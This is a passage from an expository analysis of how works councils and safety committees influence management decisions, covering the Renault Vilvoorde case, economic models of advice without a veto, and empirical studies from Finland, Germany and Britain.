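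The timing of meetings can also limit European works councils. According to the European Commission, about half of them hold only one full meeting a year, and only about 42% of their agreements contain any rules on when consultation must happen. A council that meets every May can do little about a relocation planned for September unless it has the right to an extra meeting.

The revised directive raises the minimum to two meetings a year, but only for councils that operate under the law's default rules because the two sides did not reach an agreement. There were about 20 of these in 2023. For all councils, the directive requires consultation within "a reasonable time", given the urgency of the matter. This lets the two sides deal with a small change quickly. But in a dispute, the council has to persuade a judge that two weeks were not enough, after those two weeks have already passed. A council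 that takes unreasonably long also loses its right to a written reply.

### Influencing who sits on the body or what reaches its agenda

Management can influence a body without choosing its employee members. It may hold seats, chair the meetings, decide when they take place or choose which of several bodies to consult.

*European Works Councils* (Gohde, 2005) analysed 120 company agreements. Most set up joint bodies of managers and employees, which managers tended to chair in French companies. A joint body can be useful because the managers who know the answers are in the room. But a manager who chairs it can put an important issue, such as the future of a factory, at the end of a long agenda, leaving little time to discuss it.

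At Renault, Schweitzer called the meetings of the European works council, and the company's agreement required only one a year. When the council's secretary asked for an extraordinary meeting about Vilvoorde, the agreement did not oblige Schweitzer to hold one. Eurofound reports that he scheduled a meeting for 11 March only after he spoke to the French prime minister. A union spokesman told the newspaper European Voice that Schweitzer had refused to talk to the Belgian workers and would speak only to the French works council.

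Renault and the unions amended the agreement a year later. The new text, quoted in Eurofound's *After Vilvoorde* (1998), requires the council to hold an extraordinary meeting about any exceptional cross-border decision that could significantly affect employees. The meeting must take place early enough for the discussion to influence the decision.

Renault's agreement was one of many that the law exempted because companies had signed them before the first European directive took effect. In 2023, 323 of these agreements remained, almost a third of all agreements on cross-border consultation. The revised directive ends the exemption in January 2028, and the law firm Lewis Silkin's article *Navigating the new European Works Council Directive* (2025) calls this the directive's most important change. The old agreements do not lapse, but employees in these companies will be able to ask for a new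 council under the current rules. Many may not want to, because most people interviewed for the European Commission thought the older agreements worked equally well.

Courts do not always side with employees who object to the body management chooses to consult. In 2001 the British retailer Marks & Spencer planned to close its stores in France, and three French unions challenged the legal validity of its European works council. They lost, as Personnel Today's *M&S wins right to push through cuts* (2001) reports.

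### Appealing to employees directly

An employer may also bypass the representatives and address staff directly, by holding a meeting for everyone, sending out a survey or writing to each employee with an offer. Most laws allow this, and employees may be glad to hear about a plan from the people who made it. This becomes a problem when management uses the replies as a substitute for the representatives' opinion, especially if management wrote the questions.

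In collective bargaining, management can bypass a union by making offers directly to workers, as in the British case of *Kostal v Dunkley*. Kostal, a maker of car parts, was negotiating pay with the union Unite, whose members voted against its offer. The company then wrote to employees individually and told them they would lose their Christmas bonus if they did not accept. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful because the company had not finished the bargaining procedure it had agreed with the union. Each worker can claim a fixed sum for each unlawful offer, so the remedy is expensive for a large employer.

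That protection covers unions that bargain. A British information and consultation forum has no similar protection, but an employer that surveys its employees must still consult their representatives where the law requires it.

When management appeals directly to staff, representatives can do the same. The European Parliament and Council give members of European works councils the right and the means to inform employees about a consultation, particularly before and after meetings with management, but members must still respect confidentiality. Management can therefore tell the whole company that a plant is losing money, while council members who have seen the confidential accounts and doubt the claim are not allowed to explain why.

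### Hearing the opinion and going ahead without an answer

Management can hold every meeting on time, listen politely and leave its plans unchanged. When Renault's European works council met on 11 March, Schweitzer again defended the closure and said it was irreversible. He met union representatives eight days later, and one complained that he had been "like a recording", according to Eurofound.

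The 2009 directive requires management to give a reasoned response only under its default rules. Most councils have their own agreement, so their right to a response depends on that agreement's terms. The European Commission reports that 46% of respondents to the ICF survey said their agreement obliged management to give a reasoned response, and 33% said it obliged management to take the council's opinion into account.

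From 2029, every European works council that gives its opinion within a reasonable time will be entitled to a reasoned written reply before management decides. Belgium introduced a stricter rule for collective redundancies in 1998, in a law known as the Renault Act. The employer must be able to prove that it examined and answered the representatives' questions and proposals.

A written reply can still be almost useless. Management could give a reason as vague as "Your proposal does not meet the group's strategic needs", and the European Parliament and Council do not specify how good the reason must be. Unless an employee council can challenge the reasons in court, as in the Netherlands, the main benefit of a written reply may be that employees and journalists can read it, if it is not confidential.

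### Accepting the fine as a cost

A company may choose to break the rules and pay the penalty if that costs less than following them. In March 1998 a Belgian court ordered Schweitzer to pay 10 million Belgian francs (about €250,000) over Vilvoorde, according to Eurofound's *Belgian labour court rules against French company over redundancy procedures*. The penalty was less than a thousandth of the 2.4 billion French francs (about €366 million) that Renault had set aside for the closure.

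Most fines are smaller still. The European Commission found that penalties for breaking the rules on European works councils average around €5,000 to €10,000. The maximum administrative fine is €15,000 in Germany, while Spain's limit of €187,500 is among the highest. Belgian criminal law allows fines of up to €800,000, but no court has imposed such a sum for this kind of offence.

Few disputes reach a court. Researchers have identified 160 national cases about European works councils between 1995 and early 2023, 50 of them in France. In the 2018 survey, 15.7% of members reported a serious conflict with management over how their council worked, and 16% of those conflicts went to court. Some members did not go to court because they thought the issue was not important enough, and others because they feared the consequences or had no money for a lawsuit. BusinessEurope, the European employers'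 federation, instead concludes from the low number of cases that most councils work well.

A court order that stops the decision is harder to treat as a cost. In January 2013 the Paris Court of Appeal suspended a Peugeot Citroën restructuring that would cut 8,000 jobs, because the group had not completed consultations at two sites of its parts division, Faurecia. Jobs & Hire's *French Appeals Court Suspends Peugeot’s 8,000 Job Cut Plan* (2013) quotes a company spokesman saying the negotiations would continue. But like the Dutch waiting period, a suspension only delays the decision. The factory at Aulnay-sous-Bois, which Peugeot wanted to close, stopped making cars later that year.

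The revised directive requires financial penalties that deter breaches. When national authorities set a fine, they must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the company acted deliberately. They must also consider its annual turnover, or make sure that the penalty deters in some similar way. Member states must ensure that lack of money does not keep a council out of court, for example by making the company pay the council's reasonable legal costs. But *European Works Councils Directive*, an analysis by AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, points out that the directive leaves the size of the fines and the suspension of decisions by courts up to the member states. A French council may therefore keep a stronger remedy than a council in a country that relies on fines alone.

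### The employers' case

Employers can reasonably object that consultation takes time, even when nobody is trying to obstruct it. Mondaq's *Employers, anticipate the need for prior consultation* warns French companies that it may delay an AI tool by a month, or two if the committee appoints an expert. That is a short delay for a system that will assess staff for years, but a long one for a two-week trial with five volunteers.

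Leaks are a risk when a company is listed on a stock exchange. Renault's share price rose by 15% the day after it announced the closure of Vilvoorde, so anyone who knew the day before could have made a lot of money. In research cited by the European Commission, managers said they usually inform their council just before they announce a restructuring, or at the same moment, partly because of stock market rules. A duty of confidentiality reduces the risk, and a company can share a plan with a small committee before it tells the full council. Renault kept the Vilvoorde plan from its employees but had discussed it with politicians.

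After Renault announced the closure of its Vilvoorde plant, the employers' federation, then called UNICE, also argued that the law did not need changing because the existing rules were adequate and governments only had to enforce them. It cited the French appeal ruling against Renault as proof, according to European Sources Online. But the ruling came after Renault had announced the closure, and councils in other countries could not count on a similar one, which weakens the argument.

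Management can seek a faster consultation when a matter is urgent. When share prices fell after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Personnel Today's *French ruling clarifies* argued that employers had to be able to consult on redundancies without further damaging their competitive position. The European Parliament and Council accept this to a degree. They let the two sides speed up a consultation in an emergency, and they set no minimum period that could delay a rescue plan. A supplier that suddenly loses its main customer could reasonably ask for its council's opinion within days, but an employer that has discussed a closure for a year would find the same deadline harder to justify.

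## When can advice without a veto change a decision?

Managers often accept advice they are free to reject, sometimes because the adviser knows more than they do and sometimes because rejecting it would leave them worse off. Economists have built simple mathematical models of these situations. The models leave out most of what happens in a real meeting, but they help explain why the same committee can effectively decide one matter and have no influence on the next.

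### When the adviser knows more than management

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. A chief executive who approves whatever her engineers recommend has formal authority, but the engineers have most of the real authority.

In their model, a manager and an adviser consider at least three projects that look the same to both of them at first. Some would do serious damage, so a person who has not studied them would rather do nothing than pick one at random. The manager learns the facts with probability E and the adviser with probability e. If the manager learns them, she chooses the project she likes best, whatever the adviser recommends. If only the adviser learns them, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it. If neither does, nothing happens.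 The adviser therefore has real authority when he is informed and the manager is not:

probability of real authority = (1 − E) × e

Suppose a hospital director has to choose a new system for patient records. A committee of nurses has an 80% chance of finding out which system works on a busy ward, so e = 0.8. The director is occupied with a new building and has only a 20% chance of finding out for herself. The committee has real authority if it finds out and she doesn't, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the director used to run a ward and has a 90% chance of finding out, the figure falls to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, even though the nurses know as much as before and have the same rights.

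A committee's influence therefore depends on the subject. Directors usually understand a company's debts better than its works council does, but they may not know whether two people can safely lift a new part.

The example keeps the nurses' knowledge fixed, whereas Aghion and Tirole let both sides choose how hard to investigate. An adviser who expects the manager to form her own view has less reason to do the work, so a committee may stop reading the papers if its manager checks everything. Suppose the adviser's favourite project is worth 1 to him, and the effort needed for a chance e of forming his own view lowers his payoff by e²/2. His best choice is then e = 1 − E, where E is the director's chance of forming hers. He chooses 0.8 when her chance is 0.2, but only 0.1 when it is 0.9, and his real authority then drops to 0.01.

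The manager follows an adviser only if their interests are close enough. Aghion and Tirole measure this closeness with a number α between 0 and 1. If the manager's favourite project is worth B to her, the adviser's favourite is worth αB to her on average. In their model, doing nothing is worth zero, so an uninformed manager always gains by following the adviser. But a real adviser may want something that would hurt her. If the nurses' favourite system is equally likely to save the hospital €10 million or lose it €4 million, the director should accept it, but if the possible loss is €14 million, she should keep the old system. She can still ask the nurses for evidence that rules out the loss, if they have any that she can check.

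The model fits a committee that makes proposals more closely than one that objects to them. A works council usually comments on a plan that management already favours, and the plan goes ahead if the council persuades no one. The difference matters most when time is short. Aghion and Tirole show that urgency makes a manager more likely to approve a proposal unchecked, because each week of checking is a week of lost sales. Urgency therefore helps engineers who propose a launch date, but probably not a safety committee that wants to postpone it.

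They also warn against measuring real authority by how often management overrules its advisers. Advisers may not make proposals they expect to lose, so a committee that management never overrules could be powerful, or it could be proposing only what it expects management to accept.

### Why management discounts a cautious adviser

A manager who cannot check the facts also has to consider the adviser's motives. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies advice from someone who is better informed but wants a somewhat different decision. Economists call such advice cheap talk because the adviser faces no penalty for exaggerating.

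We can apply their model to product safety. Let t be the riskiness of a new product, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A safety adviser has tested the product and knows t. Management does not know t and must choose a level of precaution a, from 0 (releasing the product at once) to 1 (a long delay with every possible safeguard). Management wants a to equal t. The adviser wants a to equal t + b, where b is her extra caution. Management's loss is (a − t)² and the adviser's is (a − t − b)², so both dislike large errors much more than small ones. Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case.

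Suppose b = 0.1 and the adviser finds a risk of 0.4, so she wants precautions of 0.5. If management took her figures at face value, she would report 0.5. Management knows this and would subtract 0.1, so she would report 0.6. Management would then subtract 0.2, and she would raise her report again. Management therefore can't rely on any exact figure she gives.

Rough messages can still work. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", with the boundary at c. On hearing "low", management knows that the risk lies between 0 and c and chooses the middle, c/2. On hearing "high", it chooses (1 + c)/2. A product exactly on the boundary must leave the adviser indifferent between the two messages, so the precaution she wants, c + b, must lie halfway between management's two responses:

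c + b = (1 + 2c)/4, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.1, the boundary between "low" and "high" is a risk of 0.3. Management responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. At a risk of 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. At 0.2, she wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so she has no reason to raise a false alarm.

When b reaches 1/4, the boundary falls to zero. The adviser would call every product risky, and management learns nothing. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, derives the condition for any number of messages N:

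1/N − 2b(N − 1) > 0

With b = 0.1, this test allows two messages but not three. The table shows the results of the most informative exchange possible at several levels of extra caution. The last column compares management's average loss with its loss if it had no adviser and always chose 0.5.

| Adviser's extra caution (b) | Distinct messages | Risks behind the strongest warning | Precaution after that warning | Reduction in management's average loss |
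|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.65 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.55 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | None |

An adviser with b = 0.2 warns about nine products in ten, so her warning raises management's response only from 0.5 to 0.55. On average, 0.55 is the right response for the products she warns about. But a product with a risk of 0.95 gets the same response as one with a risk of 0.15, because management would not believe a stronger warning.

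A more cautious adviser's reassurance carries more weight because she rarely gives it. Similarly, management has good reason to listen when an engineer who usually wants to launch asks for a delay. If an adviser is less cautious than management by 0.1, the boundary moves to 0.7 and a warning leads to precautions of 0.85.

The bias b measures how much the adviser and management disagree, not which of them is right. A company that ignores harm to outsiders will think an adviser who considers that harm is too cautious. It will also discount advice from a committee that shares its aims if it wrongly believes the committee wants more caution. Advice can be useless even when the two sides have similar interests. Dean points out that there is always another stable outcome, in which the adviser's messages mean nothing and management ignores them. Neither side can improve matters alone, so a committee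 may become useless because everyone expects it to be.

The discount also depends on management being unable to verify what it hears. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with research, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, on advisers who can withhold evidence but cannot lie. If management knows that a cautious adviser has a full set of test results, it can expect her to show every bad one and treat whatever she leaves out as harmless. Her bias then matters much less. An advisory body with access to the tests can therefore have far more influence than one that can only offer an opinion.

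### Why companies grant councils too little power

Companies often do not set up strong advisory bodies unless the law requires them to, even though good advice could help management. In *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, Freeman and Lazear (1995) explain why by looking at the joint surplus, which is what the company and its workers gain by working together, and at how the two sides divide it.

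Information can increase the surplus when times are bad. Suppose workers value their jobs at 10 if they work at a normal pace and at 6 if they work fast, while losing the job is worth 2. In a good year the company survives at either pace, but in a bad year it closes unless they work fast. Workers cannot rely on management's word that a year is bad, because management would profit by saying so every year. If good years have probability p, refusing to speed up is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) to the workers, and always working fast is worth 6. The two are equal when p = (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5.

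If 80% of years are good, workers who can't see the accounts refuse to speed up, and the company closes when a bad year comes. A works council that can read the accounts can confirm that the year is bad, so the workers speed up and both sides gain. But if only 40% of years are good, workers who can't see the accounts work fast every year. Showing them the accounts lets them slow down in good years, at the company's expense. Freeman and Lazear therefore conclude that companies share their accounts less often than would be best overall.

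They also draw on interviews that Freeman and Joel Rogers conducted in the winter of 1991–92, mostly with managers at multinationals that had works councils in Europe. Several managers praised councils for conveying bad news, because workers believed the council more readily than they believed management, but none praised councils for sharing out the gains of a good year.

Information has to reach management too. Workers may know a faster way to assemble a product but keep quiet because the company would use it to cut what it pays per piece. Workers have more reason to speak if the council has some control over how management uses the information. Aghion and Tirole similarly find that a subordinate may withhold facts that would help his manager investigate, because a better-informed manager can overrule him more often.

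Consultation can also produce solutions that neither side would have found alone. At one company covered in the interviews, management told the works council how much money the company had to save to keep an engineering facility open and left the plan to the workers. Some of their ideas worked, although managers had thought them impossible.

But talks take time. Freeman and Lazear compare them to a huddle in American football, which takes time the team could use to run another play. Suppose a company can either make two quick attempts to fix a fault, each with a 29% chance of success, or talk to its workers first and make one attempt with a 50% chance. At least one of the quick attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.71² = 0.496, so talking first is slightly better. If the talks used up the time for three attempts, the company would do better without them.

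The conflict begins when the council's power also changes who gets the surplus. Managers in Germany described councils that traded their right to a say over holiday dates for pay or benefits above the industry agreement. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Council's power | Joint surplus | Workers' share | Workers receive | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
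| Weak | 110 | 25% | 27.5 | 82.5 |
| Moderate | 120 | 35% | 42 | 78 |
| Strong | 110 | 45% | 49.5 | 60.5 |

A moderate council produces the largest surplus, but the company prefers a weak one and the workers prefer a strong one. If elections and meetings cost 4, and this is deducted before the two sides divide the surplus, the company keeps only 79.5 with a weak council. It then prefers to have no council, although a moderate one would still leave the two sides with 116 in total.

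In the general version, x is the council's power, R(x) the surplus and s(x) the workers' share. The company maximises (1 − s(x)) × R(x), so it stops adding power at the point where

R′(x) = s′(x)R(x) / (1 − s(x))

R′ and s′ are the rates at which the surplus and the workers' share grow as the council becomes more powerful. Since the right-hand side is positive, the surplus is still growing when the company stops giving the council more power.

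Both sides could gain from a bargain that Freeman and Lazear acknowledge they rule out by assumption. In the table, moving from a weak to a moderate council gains the workers 14.5 and costs the company 4.5, so both would be better off if the workers accepted 6 less in pay. Such a deal would be hard to enforce, because the company could cut pay now and weaken the council later. Something similar happened in the United States, where employers in the 1920s set up councils that at their peak covered about 10% of workers in manufacturing, mining, transport and utilities. When business turned bad, many of these employers took back the councils' limited powers and cut wages and jobs on their own.

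The argument applies less well to an AI developer's safety committee. Its members advise on risk and do not bargain over pay, so the company has less reason to fear losing some of its share of the surplus. But the committee can still delay a profitable release, and many of the people it protects are outsiders, whose losses are not counted in the surplus that the company and its staff share. Jirjahn and Smith (2017), in *Nonunion Employee Representation*, include such wider effects in their synthesis of theories about employee bodies. If outsiders bear much of the harm, a company may give its committee too little power even when the members want nothing for themselves.

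### What makes advice costly to ignore

All three models leave out some of the pressures on a manager who rejects advice. Aghion and Tirole do consider a manager who must pay to reverse a subordinate's decision, and who does so only when the gain exceeds the cost. The same reasoning applies to advice. Suppose that going against a safety committee would earn a company €2 million on most products and €20 million on a few. If ignoring the committee costs nothing, management will do so every time. If it costs €5 million in delay, lost staff or bad publicity, management will ignore the committee only on the few products where doing so earns €20 million.

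Repeated dealings can give a manager a reason to accept advice she could overrule. According to Aghion and Tirole, a patient manager may give way on minor matters to keep a reputation for intervening only when it is important, because her subordinates will then continue to work carefully. A manager who expects to leave soon has less reason to do this.

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a model by Olszewski in which an adviser who cares enough about seeming honest reveals everything she knows. But a reputation for accuracy is hard to build when accidents are rare. If management ignores a warning and nothing happens, the adviser looks too cautious, even if she correctly put the chance of an accident at one in twenty. If management delays the product and fixes it, nobody finds out whether she was right.

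Putting an opinion in writing makes it riskier for an adviser to exaggerate and for a manager to ignore her. Her colleagues can later compare her warning with the test results, and a manager who received it will find it hard to claim that nobody told him. But an adviser may also protect herself by putting warnings about everything on record, and management will then discount what she writes.

Publishing an advisory opinion brings in people who have powers the committee lacks. Customers can cancel orders, investors can sell their shares and a regulator can open an inquiry. Management may therefore change a plan before an unfavourable opinion appears, even if the opinion hasn't persuaded them. This works only if the adviser is free to publish and outsiders can understand the opinion, which is difficult when it is a technical report with many of its figures removed.

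An adviser can also threaten to resign, as some safety staff at AI developers have done. The threat is more effective if she is hard to replace, if others might follow her, or if her departure would alarm customers. It is less convincing if she needs the salary. She can resign only once, and if the most worried member of a committee leaves, the remaining members will probably be closer to management's view.

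## What do studies find that consultative bodies achieve?

The economic models show how advice can change a decision, but not how often it does. To find out, researchers compare companies that have a consultative body with those that do not. The two groups usually differ in other ways too, such as size, age and industry, so the most convincing studies use a change in the law that gave employees a right to representation in some companies but not in similar ones.

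Official records cover jobs, pay and output, but not whether consultation changed a manager's mind. We therefore know more about how these bodies affect working conditions and company performance than about how they affect decisions.

### Finland's 1991 law

The closest test of a purely advisory body comes from Finland. A law that took effect in 1991 gave employees of companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation in management. If a company and its employees could not agree on the form, the employees could claim 20% of the seats on the board or in the management group, whichever the company chose. In a survey of 300 companies in March 1992, 70% of those with representation had put employees on the management team, where they could speak but almost never had a vote.

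Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, compared companies that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with companies that had 50 to 149. They followed both groups until 1997 and used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in the larger companies − change in the smaller companies

Suppose the share of employees who lose their jobs each year rises from 15% to 18% in the larger companies and from 15% to 20% in the smaller ones. The estimated effect is 3 − 5 = −2 percentage points, even though job losses rose in both groups. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, which matters because Finland was in a deep recession and unemployment rose from 3.5% to about 16.5%.

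The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Their roughly parallel trends before 1991 support that assumption. Harju and colleagues also compared companies within the same industry, because the collapse of trade with the Soviet Union hurt some industries more than others.

The table shows their main results. The last column gives the values compatible with the data by the usual statistical standard. Where these values include zero, the result could be due to chance.

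| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who leave without a new job, per year | −2.2 points | −3.6 to −0.8 |
| Employees who move to another employer, per year | −0.7 points | −2.7 to 1.3 |
| Employees over 40 with a long sickness leave | −0.2 points | −0.8 to 0.4 |
| Average pay | 2.4% | 0% to 5% |
| Value added per employee | 7% | 1% to 14% |
| Companies that survive | 3.7 points | −0.4 to 7.8 |

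These figures probably understate the effect of the right to representation, because some companies changed size. By 1991 only 64% of the larger group still had 150 employees, and 5% of the smaller group had grown past that number. Over the whole period, being in the larger group raised a company's chance of being covered by about 0.39. Dividing −2.2 by 0.39 gives a reduction in job losses of about 5.6 points in a company covered by the law, close to the 5.7 from the full calculation.

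### Effects on decisions

Finnish employee representatives do not think they have much influence over their companies' plans. Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 of them in 2020. Between 25% and 40% thought they could influence cooperation with management, working conditions or spending on staff wellbeing. Fewer than 20% thought they could influence pay, and fewer than 5% thought they could influence production, outsourcing or investment. One representative said in an interview that "everything comes already decided".

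Managers were more positive, with 65% of them saying in the 1992 survey that representation had increased employees' influence. Both groups could be right if they had different decisions in mind, such as the running of the canteen for managers and the factory's future for representatives. The 2020 survey also has limits, since only a fifth of the representatives replied and it took place almost thirty years after the law took effect. Representatives who got a plan amended may also say they had no influence because the plan still went ahead.

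In a 2013 European survey, representatives reported how much they had influenced the most important recent decision at their workplace. Finland ranked near the bottom, and Germany and Sweden, where representatives have stronger rights, ranked near the top. This suggests that formal rights matter, although people in different countries may mean different things by "some influence".

A seat on the board does not guarantee employees influence over its decisions. France has required large companies to have employee directors since 2013. In *Labor empowerment in corporate boards*, Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux (2025) found that these directors have limited access to board committees. Because these committees prepare many of a board's decisions, an employee director may first see a proposal after other directors have discussed it in detail.

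### Effects on working conditions

The clearest effect in Finland was on job losses. The share of employees in these companies who left each year without moving to a new job fell by 2.2 percentage points from about 16%, a reduction of roughly 14%. Avoiding layoffs was one of the representatives' main goals. They had no formal say in dismissals, but they could ask for the figures and suggest alternatives, such as a shorter working week until orders recovered.

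The 2.2-point estimate, however, comes from comparing each company with its own past. Without that comparison, the estimate is only 0.6 points and could easily be due to chance. The comparison is the better approach here because some companies closed during the recession and dropped out of the data. Still, the result would be more reassuring if both methods gave similar estimates.

Research in Germany also suggests that representation protects jobs. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) reviewed studies of works councils and employee directors. Establishments with a works council had fewer dismissals and resignations. In some companies, the council had agreed to lower pay or shorter hours in exchange for a promise to keep jobs. But representation may disadvantage people looking for work, since some studies find that companies with employee representation hire less.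 This is not settled, because another German study found faster employment growth where there was a works council.

Representation has little effect on pay. In Finland, pay rose by 2.4%, with larger gains for the lowest-paid employees, but about a third of the increase came from changes in who worked at the companies. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) studied a 1994 German reform. Stock corporations founded before 10 August 1994 had to keep giving a third of their supervisory board seats to employees, while those founded later were exempt unless they had more than 500 staff. The estimated effect of the seats on pay was 1.1%, with a 95% range from −1.8% to 4%, so they could have raised pay by 3%, which employees would notice, or slightly lowered it.

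In Finland, representation had no detectable effect on long sickness leave, which is a rough measure of health and safety because it includes illnesses unrelated to work. Employees did rate their jobs somewhat better, by 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations on an index of 21 questions about such things as support from supervisors. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average employee from the 50th percentile to about the 56th or 57th. Relations between staff and management, measured on a separate index, did not clearly improve.

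### Effects on company performance

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that employee representation would discourage investment. If shareholders pay for a new machine, employees may use their influence to take the profit from it as higher wages. Shareholders who expect this will not buy the machine.

This has not happened in the companies that researchers have studied. In Finland, investment did not fall and profit margins did not change. Value added per employee, a measure of productivity, rose by about 7%. That would be a large gain from a few meetings a year, but the estimate is imprecise, with a range from 1% to 14%. When researchers test many outcomes, a few will look significant by chance. Harju and colleagues say that the fall in job losses holds up after they correct for this, but they do not include productivity among the results that do.

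German companies with employee directors invested at least as much as those without. A summary of *Labor in the Boardroom* puts their long-term capital stock 40% to 50% higher. In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, a later overview of their research, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) say only that capital intensity was, if anything, slightly higher.

Older studies found mixed results. Of 30 studies of employee directors in one survey of German research, 10 found better company performance, 11 found no effect and 9 found worse performance. Harnay and colleagues found no significant effect in France. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) examined a 2015 French rule for companies with more than 1,000 employees. Jäger and Schoefer describe the study's results as similar to those from Germany and Finland.

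Many managers seem content with the arrangements. In a survey of Swedish corporate directors, 76% had a positive view of employee representation and 5% a negative one. About 80% of Dutch managers said works councils made no difference to efficiency or innovation. In Germany, opinion depended on how many board seats employees had. When employees held a third of the seats, 57% of companies called this an advantage and 19% a disadvantage, compared with 34% and 38% when they held half.

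### Workplace safety committees

Safety committees are especially relevant here because they deal with risk. The best-known study of them, *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995), used a 1990 survey covering 432 private manufacturing plants in Britain. It compared plants where management handled safety alone with plants that had various kinds of committee, controlling for size, region, industry and the make-up of the workforce.

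Plants where management acted alone on safety had an estimated 10.6 serious injuries a year per 1,000 employees. Plants with a safety committee whose employee members were all chosen by unions had 5.7 fewer, a difference of more than half. British officials cited this result in arguing for more employee involvement in safety, and *The Union Effect*, a publication by Britain's union federation, the TUC, also cites it.

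In *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004) repeated the analysis on the same survey and got very different figures. The table shows estimated injuries per 1,000 employees.

| Who handles safety | Original study | Repeat analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Management alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Safety committee, all employee members chosen by unions | 4.9 | 4.5 |
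| Safety committee, some chosen by unions | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Safety committee, none chosen by unions | 5.7 | 4.1 |

The estimate for management alone fell from 10.6 to 5.1, while the estimates for the committees changed much less, so most of the committees' apparent benefit disappeared. An all-union committee was now associated with 12% fewer injuries than management alone, instead of 54% fewer, and chance could explain the remaining difference.

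Nichols and colleagues think the original model had too many variables for the data. It used 42 variables for 432 plants, and one industry was represented by only four plants. A plant with 50 employees and an average injury rate would have one serious injury about every four years, so many plants reported none in a single year. In such a small sample, moving a few plants to another category can change the result. The repeat analysis could not match the original sample completely because the published article did not explain exactly how the plants were sorted.

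Officials also misread the original result, which compared plants with union safety committees to plants where management acted alone. In 2003 the Health and Safety Commission, then the responsible British authority, claimed that organisations with such committees had 50% fewer injuries than average. Even the original estimate for these plants, 4.9 injuries per 1,000 employees, was only about 8% below the manufacturing average of 5.3.

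Nichols and colleagues then simplified the model by merging the 19 industries into three and all forms of employee involvement into one. They also examined a later survey, from 1998. They concluded that the evidence supports the more general claim that companies should not leave safety to management alone, but does not show which kind of committee works best.

If a chemical plant has a major fire once in fifty years, researchers can learn almost nothing about its safety committee from ten years without one. They could learn more from the committee's work, for example by counting the hazards it reported and how many of them management fixed.

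### Does union backing help?

There are good reasons to expect a union to strengthen a safety committee. The union can train the committee's members, pay for an independent expert and support a member whose complaints annoy her manager. It can also raise the committee's concerns again in pay talks, where management needs the union's agreement.

The 1995 study offers only weak evidence that union backing is decisive. Committees with no union-chosen members did almost as well as all-union committees, and better than mixed ones. If union backing were decisive, we would expect the mixed committees to fall between the other two.

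Three years after their critical paper, Tasiran, Nichols and Walters reanalysed the original data with better statistical methods and reached a more favourable conclusion. Their *Trade unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety* (2007) found that plants did better when they had safety representatives and unions had a say in the committee. Litwin's *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain* (2000) used the 1998 survey and found that unions were more common in accident-prone workplaces but reduced injuries there.

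Union backing therefore probably helps, but nobody has shown by how much. Results changed when researchers used different methods on the same plants. Injury reporting also makes the effect harder to measure, because employees with union support may be more willing to report injuries. A good representative could therefore increase the number of recorded injuries even while making the plant safer.

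### Why cause is hard to show

Studies of employee bodies have a selection problem. Companies do not acquire these bodies at random, so whatever led a company to have one may also explain its results. For example, if unions are most common in dangerous workplaces, a simple comparison will make it seem that unions cause injuries.

Selection can make an employee body seem more effective than it is. In Norway, employees earn more and have steadier incomes in companies with employee directors. Blandhol and colleagues (2020) found that this is because these companies tend to be larger and more unionised, and such companies pay better anyway. Among companies of similar size and union membership, employee directors made little or no difference. Similarly, a manager who already listens to her staff may welcome a council, which then gets the credit for good relations that existed before it.

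Selection can also make a body look less effective than it is. German employees are more likely to set up a works council when their jobs are in danger, for example in a recession or after a change of owner. If half of a firm's employees lose their jobs the year after they set up a council, the council will seem to have failed, even if all of them would have lost their jobs without it.

Comparing a company before and after it sets up a body does not by itself show what the body achieved. Suppose a sawmill that normally has about four injuries a year has nine one year, and sets up a safety committee in response. The next year it will probably have about four again, even if the committee does nothing useful.

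Studies of changes in the law avoid much of this, because companies did not choose when the law would apply to them. But a law may change several things at once. In France, companies that reach 50 employees have had to set up a works council and follow stricter rules on dismissals. One study found that crossing the threshold was costly for companies, but attributed this mainly to the dismissal rules. The Finnish law is unusual because it gave employees a voice without changing much else. Even so, a result from a severe recession may not apply when few companies are considering layoffs.

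### Influence that leaves no record

A consultative body can also change a decision before it sees the proposal. Suppose the owner of a printing company wants to cut 60 jobs. He expects the employee representatives to object, so he proposes cutting 40. They object, and he cuts 40. Someone reading the minutes would conclude that the representatives had no effect, although they may have saved 20 jobs.

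The minutes can also overstate the representatives' influence. If the owner only wanted to cut 40 jobs, he could propose 60 and then agree to 40. The representatives would seem to have saved 20 jobs when they had saved none. Counting changed plans therefore has the same weakness as counting overruled advice, which Aghion and Tirole warned against.

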